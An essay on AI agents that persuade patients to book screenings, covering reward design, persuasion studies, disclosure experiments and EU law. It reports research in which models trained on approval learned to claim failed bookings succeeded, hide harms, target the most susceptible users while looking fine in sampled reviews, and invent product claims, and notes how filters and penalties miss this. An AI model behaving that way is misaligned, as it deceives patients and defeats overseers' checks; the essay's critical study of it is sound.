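A bandit that starts with no data on how well either message works will quickly come to favor the one that hides the harms. After ten trials of each, with seven people agreeing to that message and three to the other, it wins about 96% of the random draws. After a hundred trials of each, with 67 and 32 agreeing, it wins practically all of them. Throughout, the software has data only on how often people agree to each message, not on harms.

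Now suppose that a questionnaire shows that 80% of the people who agreed to the honest message were making an informed choice, compared with 30% of those who agreed to the other. These two percentages are invented. Out of 1,000 people who get each message:

| | Harms included | Harms hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 318 | 667 |
| Agree and are informed | 254 | 200 |
| Agree but are not informed | 64 | 467 |

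Informed agreement is about 25% for the honest message and 20% for the other, so the ranking reverses. A bandit rewarded for informed agreement would learn to include the harms.

The reversal depends on the invented percentages. If more than about 38% of the people who agreed in response to the second message were informed, perhaps because their doctors had already explained the harms, the second message would score higher on this measure too. The programme would still have hidden the harms from everyone it wrote to, so a better score wouldn't justify the message.

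Rewarding informed agreement also leaves out the 682 people who declined after receiving the honest message, many of whom may have understood it. That might be acceptable for a measles vaccine, but for a PSA test the reward should count informed decisions to decline as well as to accept.

### When a language model writes the messages

A language model can invent new ways to pressure someone, while a bandit algorithm can only choose among the messages it has. Developers can steer a language model towards uptake simply by telling it to persuade. They can also add a second model that predicts which reply will work best, or retrain the original model on the replies that worked.

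A model that has only instructions doesn't learn from bookings, but it can still favor certain kinds of message. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, the language model chose messages about the benefits of exercise 60–70% of the time when it was free to pick the technique. Nobody had trained it on the participants' ratings, so it hadn't learned to choose these messages to earn reward. Its instructions may partly explain the preference, since they linked a positive, growth-minded outlook with messages about benefits.

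The bandit algorithms in that study learned from people's ratings of how helpful each message was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Messages about benefits averaged 3.74 and warnings about inactivity 2.93, so software trained on these ratings was unlikely to favour warnings. Rewarding bookings instead could lead to different results because people can dislike a message and still act on it, as Tom did.

Participants also told the system about things they wouldn't normally discuss with other people, such as a relative's death, partly because no person would judge them. The system used what they wrote to make its replies more relevant. An outreach agent rewarded for bookings would get the same kind of personal information and could use it to find out what makes each patient give in.

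### Persuasion and accuracy

In experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to select the replies. They trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. With two freely available models, this method moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

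Other comparisons showed larger losses in accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence suggests that the models' errors were more likely a by-product of persuasion than the reason it worked. Persuasive models made many more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate but no more persuasive.

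If false claims add little persuasion, a health system can insist on accuracy without losing many bookings. But leaving out the harms more than doubled willingness in Copenhagen, so a health system that checks only for false statements could miss the fault that raises bookings most. Both findings are about what people said, not what they did, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied politics, so the effects on bookings may be much smaller.

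### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about retraining in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or question whether they should travel at all.

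In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers arranged for users who tried it to enjoy it and then rate the model more highly, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

Williams and colleagues also tested a group of users in which only 2% would reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A reviewer reading a random sample of its conversations would probably have found little wrong.

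The researchers simulated the users and wrote their weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how many real patients have them. It also used small models that are now well out of date. It does show that a model trained on an ordinary reward can learn to target people who respond to harmful messages, if it has any clue to who they are. An outreach agent usually has better clues than these models did, because it can have a patient's health record.

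In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found a related problem without designing simulated users to reward harm. They had two small models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and they trained it on the one that most of the audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful.

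In one sales example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. An outreach agent might similarly promise that "most people are back at work the same afternoon" because patients find the claim reassuring, even though no clinician has approved it.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the share of misleading pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. They used another AI model to identify misleading pitches, and its results for the untrained model varied by more than this increase from one run to the next. The increase was much clearer on social media for one model, whose rate of false claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, though the other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

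The pattern also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but election falsehoods didn't increase on average. So training for approval can make a model less honest, but doesn't always.

One effect of the training carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, readers chose the trained model's product description 56% of the time, almost exactly the rate predicted in simulation. This doesn't show that they preferred the misleading parts.

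The problem may be worse in health than in sales, because the people a campaign misleads often can't give the feedback that would correct it. A customer who was promised a silicone watch case can see that it's plastic and leave a bad review. A patient whose mammogram is clear can't tell whether the message exaggerated the benefit of screening, and a woman treated for an overdiagnosed cancer may be grateful to the sender.

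### Who pays for a booking?

A contractor's payment can also push its staff and software in the same direction. Sierra, which sells AI agents to businesses, charges by result. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) reports a November interview with Sierra's co-founder Clay Bavor, who listed successful appointments among the results Sierra can bill for and said there is a charge "if and only if that happens". He didn't name the health provider whose mammogram bookings had doubled, or say how many of the women went on to have the mammogram.

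Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* describes software that contacts customers over days, weeks or months and learns from each sale or refusal. A US healthcare provider is using it to arrange specialist visits, and the software plans its steps to "maximize the odds of the appointment getting scheduled". These patients already have a referral, so most probably want the visit. The same goal would be far more troubling in outreach to women who haven't decided whether to have a mammogram.

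Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that this pricing aligns incentives. It does align Sierra's incentives with those of the business that hires it, but a patient isn't a party to the contract, and her interests count only if the agreed result includes them.

Some results are also much easier to sell than others. According to Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), charging for results works only when a customer can clearly credit the result to the software. A booking at the end of a phone call is easy to credit this way. It is much harder to credit one call with a patient's understanding of overdiagnosis, and impossible to credit it with the absence of a cancer death 13 years later. Contracts will therefore tend to pay for bookings even when both sides care about health.

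The client often has a similar incentive. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays bonuses to private plans with high quality ratings. The ratings include the share of eligible members who have had breast and bowel screening, and the share who keep refilling certain drugs for diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. This gives insurers a good reason to find people they have neglected. But a woman who understands mammography and declines it lowers the screening figure as much as a woman nobody contacted, and a patient who stops her statin because her legs ache can lower the refill figure.

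Drug makers earn money from refills, so they benefit from adherence, which means patients taking a drug as prescribed. Many patients stop treatments that would help them, and a company that pays for reminders may help those patients. But the company has much less to gain financially from an agent that asks patients whether the drug is making them ill.

### The case for payment by result

A contractor that charges by the booking has to find out why people aren't booking, while one that charges by the call earns more by making more calls, even useless ones. In Bavor's example, the agent asked the woman when she was free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders, none of which is manipulative. The trials of mailed kits and reminders also suggest that removing obstacles raises uptake more than clever wording does, so software rewarded for bookings may spend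 much of its time learning to be helpful.

This defence works best at the start of a campaign. Suppose 300 of 1,000 overdue patients are like Ellen and need only a convenient appointment. Once the agent has booked them, further bookings must come from people who are undecided or unwilling. The contractor still earns the same fee for each booking, but helpfulness alone now produces fewer of them.

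A contractor can't open a clinic on Saturdays or waive a patient's bill, but it can change its wording at almost no cost. A health system that pays by result should therefore deal with the expensive obstacles itself rather than leave the contractor with only persuasion.

Paying for completed examinations is better than paying for bookings, because it gives the contractor a reason to help patients with transport and preparation. But it doesn't prevent manipulation, since people who book out of fear may well turn up.

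### Fixed messages

The simplest safeguard is to let software choose only from messages that clinicians and patients have approved. The software then can't invent claims, and reviewers can delete a message that hides harms instead of relying on the software to learn to avoid it.

But the messages in a library can be flawed. Official screening materials often leave out harms, as Gram and colleagues describe. Approving each message also doesn't control which patients get the most alarming one. Fixed messages can also be unhelpful. In the exercise study, they averaged about 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.8 for language models' messages. The fixed messages were also shorter, which may explain some of the gap. One participant described writing a whole paragraph and getting a reply that just asked for the number of minutes walked.

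One compromise is to keep the statements about benefits, harms and alternatives fixed and let a language model adapt the rest. The hybrid system in the exercise study worked somewhat like this, with a bandit choosing the technique and the model using it to write a personalised message. Reviewers could see which technique the bandit chose, but would still have to read the messages to check whether the model had kept to it.

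### Rewards that count understanding

In the two-message example, hiding the harms is no longer rewarded if a booking counts only when the patient understands what she has booked. A short questionnaire could measure understanding, but software can learn to raise patients' scores without informing them. An agent might tell each patient the answers to three questions just before asking them, and she might forget the answers by the evening.

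Missing answers are another problem. If confused patients are less likely to reply, a campaign will look better than it is. If the software can choose whom to contact, it may also select mostly educated patients, who are more likely to answer correctly, and miss the people who most need an explanation. The health system can reduce both problems by varying the questions, following up a random sample, and not letting the software choose the patients.

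Even an accurate measure of understanding doesn't detect pressure. A patient may know all the figures and still book because the agent has called nine times. Limits on contact therefore have to be fixed rules that the software can't relax to get more bookings.

### Penalties and filters

A developer can subtract points when a message shames a patient or leaves out a serious harm. The penalty needed depends on how often a checker catches the offence. In the two-message example, hiding the harms produces about 0.35 more bookings per person. If the checker catches every such message, any penalty above 0.35 bookings will make the honest message score higher. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 3.5 bookings. If it never recognises a particular omission, no penalty is large enough.

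Filters have a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the travel setting, this could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

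Penalties are still useful for faults that a checker can identify reliably, such as a false deadline or a call after a patient has said no. But no number of extra bookings would justify these faults, so blocking them is usually better than penalizing them.

### Limits on learning

A health system can also limit what the software learns. It could let a bandit learn which clinic, channel and time of day suit a patient, but not whether she responds to fear, guilt or a doctor's name. It can remove sensitive facts, such as Marta's bereavement, from the data. The software will then miss some chances to help patients, but it will also have fewer ways to exploit them.

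Harmless facts can stand in for sensitive ones. Marta's sleeping tablets, a change of next of kin and a run of missed appointments might together reveal that she is grieving. Williams and colleagues found that their model could still target susceptible users when they were not described as gullible. Even a bandit that controls only timing might learn to call people late in the evening, when they are too tired to argue, so its calling hours need limits too.

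Sierra sells controls that could support some of these rules. Clients can set exact wording where they need it, require a person's approval for certain actions, and see what triggered each contact. But by default, agents have full autonomy over their messages, so a client has to decide to restrict them.

The contract can remove part of the temptation by paying the contractor the same fee whether a patient books or declines, provided she has heard the main benefits and harms. But because a quick "no" costs the contractor less than a careful conversation, it might rush through the facts and hang up on someone who wanted help. The health system would therefore have to check a sample of refusals as well as bookings.

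For the PSA test, it suits a health system to pay its contractor for each patient who reaches a decision, whether or not they take the test. For the measles vaccine, it can reasonably pay for each child vaccinated, as long as fixed rules keep the contractor honest.

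## Telling patients about the AI and about the influence

Tom can't tell from his text message that software chose it because alarming messages fill appointments, or that a contractor earns a fee if he books. The health system could tell him, but it has four separate things to disclose and can reveal any one while hiding the rest.

| What the sender discloses | What the patient can do with it |
|---|---|
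| An AI wrote the message or is speaking | Ask for a person, interrupt without feeling rude, and check medical claims |
| Who sent it and who gains | Confirm that it is genuine, and allow for the sender's interest |
| It is meant to persuade | Ask what the sender has left out |
| Which personal data shaped it | Correct a mistake, or object to the use of a private fact |

The last of these is useful even to a patient who doesn't mind the influence. If a woman hears that the clinic called because it has no record of a colonoscopy, she can explain that she had one at another hospital.

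An agent that introduces itself as "an AI helper, here to answer your questions" tells patients it is an AI but hides that its job is to get bookings. Similarly, people in the colorectal screening trial were told to expect a neutral AI, but the chatbot was instructed to persuade them.

### What an AI label changes

Patients can like an AI-written message and still dislike learning that an AI wrote it. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Members read imaginary exchanges about a refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors had written some of the replies and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the others. A label credited each reply to a doctor, an AI or nobody,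 and some labels were false.

On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for how cared for people felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The drop was small, with 78% of people satisfied with replies labelled as AI and 82% with replies labelled as human. It wasn't detectably larger when the topic was more serious. But these were volunteers, mostly with degrees, who were imagining an answer to their own question, so a patient who gets a call she didn't ask for may mind more.

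*Working with AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023), an earlier vaccine study, found much the same pattern. It showed 1,496 people a message about Covid vaccination written by either the CDC or GPT-3, a model now long out of date. People rated the arguments in GPT-3's messages at 3.93 out of 5 without a label and 3.60 with an AI label. The labels made no clear difference to people's attitudes towards vaccination.

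Labels also seem to have little effect on how much a message changes people's opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no reliable difference between the groups. However, older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, which matters for screening because most of the people it invites are middle-aged or older.

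AI labels may also affect health messages differently from policy messages. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

A label can also have no effect because people don't see it. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. Half of them also got a line underneath disclosing this. The line didn't change how trustworthy these readers found the text, but only 41.5% of them noticed it. Those who did tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition. A health system that prints "written by AI" at the bottom of a letter therefore can't assume that patients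 will notice, least of all those who already struggle with health information.

### Disclosing the aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of persuasive intent. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group got no disclosure. Another saw a prominent card and banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order not to reveal its goal. The chatbot was identical for all three groups.

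Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. People who saw the instructions mentally argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign's methods.

The AI label probably had no effect because people knew without it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. A patient who hears a natural voice on the phone may not know it is an AI, so a spoken label could matter more than the label did here.

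The larger effect is harder to interpret because people learned both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that it had been instructed to hide this. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An honest outreach agent would have no such instruction to reveal, so it might lose less influence. It might also lose more, because a patient can hang up at the first sentence, while participants had to stay for at least two exchanges.

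### Nudges that work after people know about them

Defaults seem to lose less of their effect when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a document stating what treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. Depending on the version, the form had answers already ticked to accept treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes or to decline them in favour of comfort.

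Among people who got no warning about the ticks, 46.9% chose comfort when the form favoured it and 30.2% when the form favoured prolonging life. With a warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%. The warning shrank the gap from about 17 percentage points to about 10. The researchers then told the unwarned group about the ticks and gave them a blank form to fill in again, but a gap of 11 points remained. The choices were hypothetical and most participants were highly educated, so patients facing a real decision could respond differently.

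In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and invited them to donate some of it to a climate fund. Most groups saw a button already set to €8.

| What students saw | Average donation |
|---|---|
| No preset amount | €1.67 |
| €8 button, no notice | €3.24 |
| €8 button, told it might influence them | €2.49 |
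| €8 button, told it was meant to encourage higher donations | €2.92 |
| €8 button, told both | €2.85 |

The differences between the four groups with a button could be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that defaults can be disclosed and still work. That is a generous reading of an experiment with only about 40 people in each group. The button raised roughly half as much extra money when students were told it might influence them, and a larger experiment might find that this difference is real.

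The wider evidence is also mostly about defaults. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that nudges with a notice changed behaviour slightly more than nudges without one. This advantage disappeared when the analysis included only studies that had a group with no nudge. Defaults accounted for 103 of the 117 comparisons, and only two of the studies took place in the field with real consequences. In *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 people, participants who learned about a default were more likely to keep it, but only if they took their time to decide. Hardly any of this research is about fear, guilt or repeated phone calls.

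### Does surviving disclosure make a nudge acceptable?

A manager might use these results to defend any nudge that she is willing to disclose. Her defence needs three premises:

1. A nudge wrongs people only if it is hidden.
2. Once the sender has disclosed it, it is no longer hidden.
3. A patient who knows about the nudge and still goes along with it has accepted it.

The first premise fails because guilt trips and fear appeals can manipulate even people who see through them. If Tom's text had opened with "We wrote this message to frighten you into booking", he would probably still have lain awake.

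The second is only partly true. Many readers miss a notice, and those who read it may learn that an influence exists without learning how it works. In the virtual reality experiment, for example, one participant knew about the sensing but couldn't tell how the chatbot used it.

The experiments undermine the third premise. Loewenstein and colleagues told people that other participants had forms with the opposite answers ticked, so the ticks couldn't serve as a recommendation. The ticks still affected whether people said they would want treatment to keep them alive. It would be strange to say those people had agreed to let a random assignment decide this. Similarly, Tom's booking may show only that he was frightened.

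Disclosure is more useful for finding bad messages than for approving good ones. If patients stop responding to a message once they know how it works, it may have depended on their not knowing. But some people may also reject any advice that feels pushy, as the Copenhagen pamphlet trial suggested. A message that still works after disclosure has to pass the other tests too, such as whether it is accurate and patients can easily refuse.

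### May a sender stay silent to protect uptake?

Other managers will worry that disclosure puts some patients off getting care. They could argue that the care helps patients and that a health system shouldn't harm them for the sake of a notice.

It is reasonable to assume that the care helps if it is a measles vaccine, but not if it is a PSA test.

There is little evidence on whether disclosure would put many patients off. The Duke survey measured satisfaction, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured political opinions. None of these label experiments counted completed screenings or vaccinations.

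If disclosure does reduce uptake, the manager still has to ask whether the lost bookings would have been informed choices. In an invented example, an agent calls 1,000 patients about bowel screening without saying that it aims to persuade them, and 200 have the test, 90 of them after an informed choice. When the agent discloses this aim, more patients ask about the harms, and 160 have the test, 110 of them after an informed choice. Uptake falls from 20% to 16%, but informed uptake rises from 9% to 11%. In practice, informed uptake could also fall if patients hang up on hearing "AI" and never learn that they are due for a test.

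Even a real loss wouldn't justify hiding the AI from patients. A doctor may not hide a drug's side effects to keep a patient from refusing it, and a sender who hides the AI for fear of refusals does much the same. Cavalier and colleagues also argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, regardless of how knowing affects their satisfaction. The hardest case is a measles outbreak in which many parents distrust AI, because their refusals endanger other people's children. But the health system could have nurses call those parents, which would respect their objection and might well get more children vaccinated.

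### Names, signatures, voices and concern

An agent can say it is an AI and still rely on patients' trust in people. In the vaccine study by Karinshak and colleagues, people rated their trust in doctors at 3.98 out of 5, in the CDC at 3.77 and in AI at 3.10. That gap makes it tempting to present an AI's message as a doctor's, although messages labeled as a doctor's didn't reliably seem more effective than those labeled as an AI's.

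A human name is the mildest of these devices. "Ana, the clinic's automated assistant" misleads hardly anyone, whereas "Hi, it's Ana from the clinic" encourages the patient to picture one of her doctor's colleagues, who will remember the call. A job title implies more. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults health advice from "Nurse Dobson", an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible than advice from either AI. But the more sceptical people were of medicine, the more competent they thought the AI nurse and the less competent the human one. The title "AI nurse" discloses the AI but still suggests a nurse's training and accountability, and patients who trust real nurses least may be the most inclined to believe in an AI nurse.

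A clinician's signature implies that the clinician has at least read the message. When Duke patients ranked five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular, ranked first by a third of them, credited the message to Dr T "with the support of automated tools". That wording may be fair when a doctor edits a draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real trials of AI drafts seldom used them and nearly always edited those they did use. But nobody edits each message in a campaign that sends 100,000, so the same wording would be false there. The Duke team wrote all five versions partly to make patients comfortable, and a comfortable wording isn't necessarily accurate. A true but less popular disclosure would be "An AI wrote this message. Dr T approved the general advice but has not reviewed your record."

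A cloned voice is more misleading because a patient who recognises Dr Shah's voice reasonably concludes that Dr Shah is talking to her. A recording doesn't have this problem if the clinic introduces it as one, since Dr Shah did say those words. A clone can say things Dr Shah never said, including a reply to the patient's refusal. Announcing that the voice is artificial corrects the false belief, but the patient may still find it harder to say no to a voice she knows. A health system has no good reason to use a cloned voice for persuasion.

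Language models readily express concern. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), three older models answered posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all of the models' replies contained expressions of trust like the one in the title, which were among the rarest features of the human replies that had changed someone's mind. A person who says "I understand" has usually listened and might change their advice because of what they heard. When a model opens almost every reply this way, the patient can't tell from the phrase whether it has taken in what they said. An agent can instead restate the patient's point, as in "You're worried about the injury risk", which the patient can correct if it is wrong.

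### Asking to be pressed

Some patients want to be pressured. Joan, a hypothetical 66-year-old patient, takes tablets for high blood pressure but stops whenever she feels well. She regrets this every time, so she asks her pharmacy's AI agent to ring her each evening, to refuse "I'll do it later" as an answer, and to remind her of her father's stroke.

Because she asked for those calls and the reminder, the agent is helping her carry out her own decision. She chose the goal and the methods, and she knows in advance how they will work on her. Without her request, the calls would be nagging and the reminder would exploit her grief. Her case differs from Tom's even if both feel equally uncomfortable on the phone.

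When Joan says "leave me alone" one night, she could be showing the reluctance she wanted help with, or she could have changed her mind. The agent can ask once whether she wants to skip tonight or end the arrangement, and must then do what she says. If she says that the tablets make her dizzy, her original request no longer applies, because she asked for help with forgetting and putting things off, not with ignoring side effects. The agent should stop pressing and put her through to a pharmacist. The arrangement should also expire after a few months unless she renews it.

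General consent covers much less. A patient who ticks "I agree to receive health messages" can expect appointment reminders and perhaps an invitation to screening. She hasn't agreed to frightening messages, a cloned voice or wording based on her bereavement, because she had no reason to expect them. If the clinic ticked the box for her, she may not have agreed to anything.

Cavalier and colleagues suggest letting each patient choose whether to receive information about AI, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A patient tired of hearing the notice on every call could sensibly turn it off. She should still get a new notice if the agent's purpose changes, for example from confirming her appointments to persuading her to have a test.

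### An opening for a call

All four disclosures fit into the start of a phone call. Once Tom has confirmed who he is, so that the agent doesn't discuss his records with someone else, it could say:

> "This is an AI assistant calling for Lakeside Clinic, which earns money from bowel tests. I'm calling to encourage you to have one, but it's your choice. From your records, I'm using only your age and past tests. Would you like to hear the benefits and harms, or shall I stop here?"

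That is 52 words, or about 20 seconds of speech. The clinic would have to keep it accurate. If a contractor earns a fee for each booking, the agent should mention that too. If the software also uses Tom's postcode or his replies to earlier messages, the sentence about his records is false. For a PSA test, the clinic should change the agent's goal as well as its script, so that the agent can truthfully say, "I'm calling to help you decide whether to have one."

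## What the law forbids and requires

A message can wrong a patient without breaking any law. Most rules on outreach cover who may use a patient's records, whether she agreed to automated calls, and whether she knows an AI is speaking. The European Union also bans some manipulation by AI, but only where serious harm is likely.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if four things are all true:

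1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

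The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets each condition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Suppose Tom's alarming text came from a hospital in Dublin and was about a PSA test instead of a colonoscopy. He books the test that night. The result is raised, so a doctor does a needle biopsy of his prostate, which finds no cancer. Tom would have declined the blood test if he had known about the harms, so the message led him to a biopsy he didn't need.

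The text probably meets the condition on technique. The European Commission's examples include a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to personal data or exploits individual vulnerabilities. The hospital need not have intended this, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. Software that learned to use fear because it increased bookings fits that description. The hospital could reply that the manipulation was incidental and that it took suitable precautions, but this would be hard to argue if it had measured only bookings.

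The text plausibly also impaired Tom's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission interprets an informed decision as requiring knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. The text told Tom almost none of this. Its accuracy is no defence, since the Commission accepts that true information can mislead because of how it is presented. Authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they can look at one person's case when a message is highly personalised. The hospital has a stronger defence if a doctor explained the harms before taking Tom's blood, because he could then reconsider.

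The case is weakest on harm. The Commission treats bruises and temporary discomfort as minor, and many men suffer little worse from a biopsy, though a few get a serious infection. In an invented example, the alarming text brings in 2,000 extra men, 200 of them have a biopsy, and four go to hospital with infections. Each man who responds has a 1 in 500 chance of this harm, which hardly sounds "reasonably likely", but the hospital could expect some men to suffer it. The Commission lists the number of people affected as a factor in whether harm is significant, so an authority could reasonably look at the whole campaign. The case would be even stronger if some men had needless treatment that left them incontinent.

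The ban probably doesn't apply if we consider only Tom's biopsy. One of the Commission's examples also helps the hospital. In it, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and the Commission concludes that this is unlikely to cause significant harm because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. That conclusion follows from the Act's wording, but it leaves health systems a lot of room to manipulate patients for the patients' own good.

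### Medical treatment and vulnerable patients

A hospital might also claim a medical exception. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, states that the ban shouldn't affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, that follow medical standards, "for example explicit consent of the individuals". Tom was healthy, hadn't asked the hospital to contact him, and hadn't given such consent. The recital therefore gives little support to an alarming invitation, though it may protect a therapist's software.

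Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or particular social or economic circumstances such as extreme poverty. The ban still requires distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission's example is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with expensive medical treatments. An insurer that pressed costly scans on patients with dementia would clearly risk breaching the ban.

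The list leaves out many weaknesses that outreach software could find. Tom's fearfulness isn't on it unless it amounts to a disability. The Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone may experience it, and Marta's grief would probably be excluded for the same reason. Exploiting Tom's fearfulness or Marta's grief could still break the general ban in Article 5(1)(a) if it met all four conditions.

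### The European duty to reveal an AI

The disclosure rule is much easier to break because a breach doesn't require harm. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply an AI system must design it so that people know when they are interacting with it.

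In its full guidelines, the European Commission (2026) makes clear that this disclosure duty covers contact the AI starts, including phone calls. An agent must reveal that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. On the phone, it should say so aloud at the start of the call, and a tone or a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The word "assistant" alone is too vague, so "Ana, the clinic's assistant" would fail. "Automated assistant" is better, but "AI assistant" is safer.

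An exception applies when the AI is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt. A supplier can't rely on it when the calls may reach the public, including older people. The Commission also thinks reminders during the conversation are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice.

The rules have more gaps for written messages. If a nurse properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it herself, the patient isn't interacting with the AI. A one-way letter probably isn't an interaction either. Its text may need a machine-readable mark showing that an AI generated it, but the patient can't see that mark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. It didn't delay the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

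Article 50 also requires an organisation to tell people when it uses emotion recognition on them. If an outreach agent infers distress from a patient's voice, the organisation may therefore need to give a second notice, even if the agent uses the information only to respond more gently. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the 2026 regulation postponed the resulting extra duties to 2 December 2027.

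None of this requires the agent to disclose that it is meant to secure a booking or that someone earns a fee for it. Disclosing this may still help a company defend itself under Article 5, because the Commission's description of lawful persuasion includes explaining the system's objectives.

### Data protection and paid care in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use health data, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care under professional secrecy. It must also use the data fairly and only for purposes compatible with the original one. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as their health or behaviour, so automatically scoring patients on how they react to fear is profiling.

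A clinic can usually justify checking Marta's record to see whether her screening is due. It would have trouble justifying using what she told her doctor about her husband's death to choose a more upsetting text, because she didn't share it for that purpose and would hardly expect it to be used that way. Patients can also object to some kinds of profiling, and can always stop the use of their data for direct marketing.

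The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone treatment could qualify, but choosing which paragraph to send probably doesn't. Data protection law gives patients much less protection when a hospital sends the same frightening message to everyone, because the hospital doesn't need to profile anyone to do so.

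Consumer law may protect patients who pay for their care more than the AI Act does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions that affect a purchase, even if they cause no significant harm. When authorities judge whether a sales practice is aggressive, they also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A private clinic that used Marta's bereavement to sell her a scan could break this rule. A free public screening programme that sent her the same message probably wouldn't, because it isn't selling her anything.

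### Treatment or marketing in the United States

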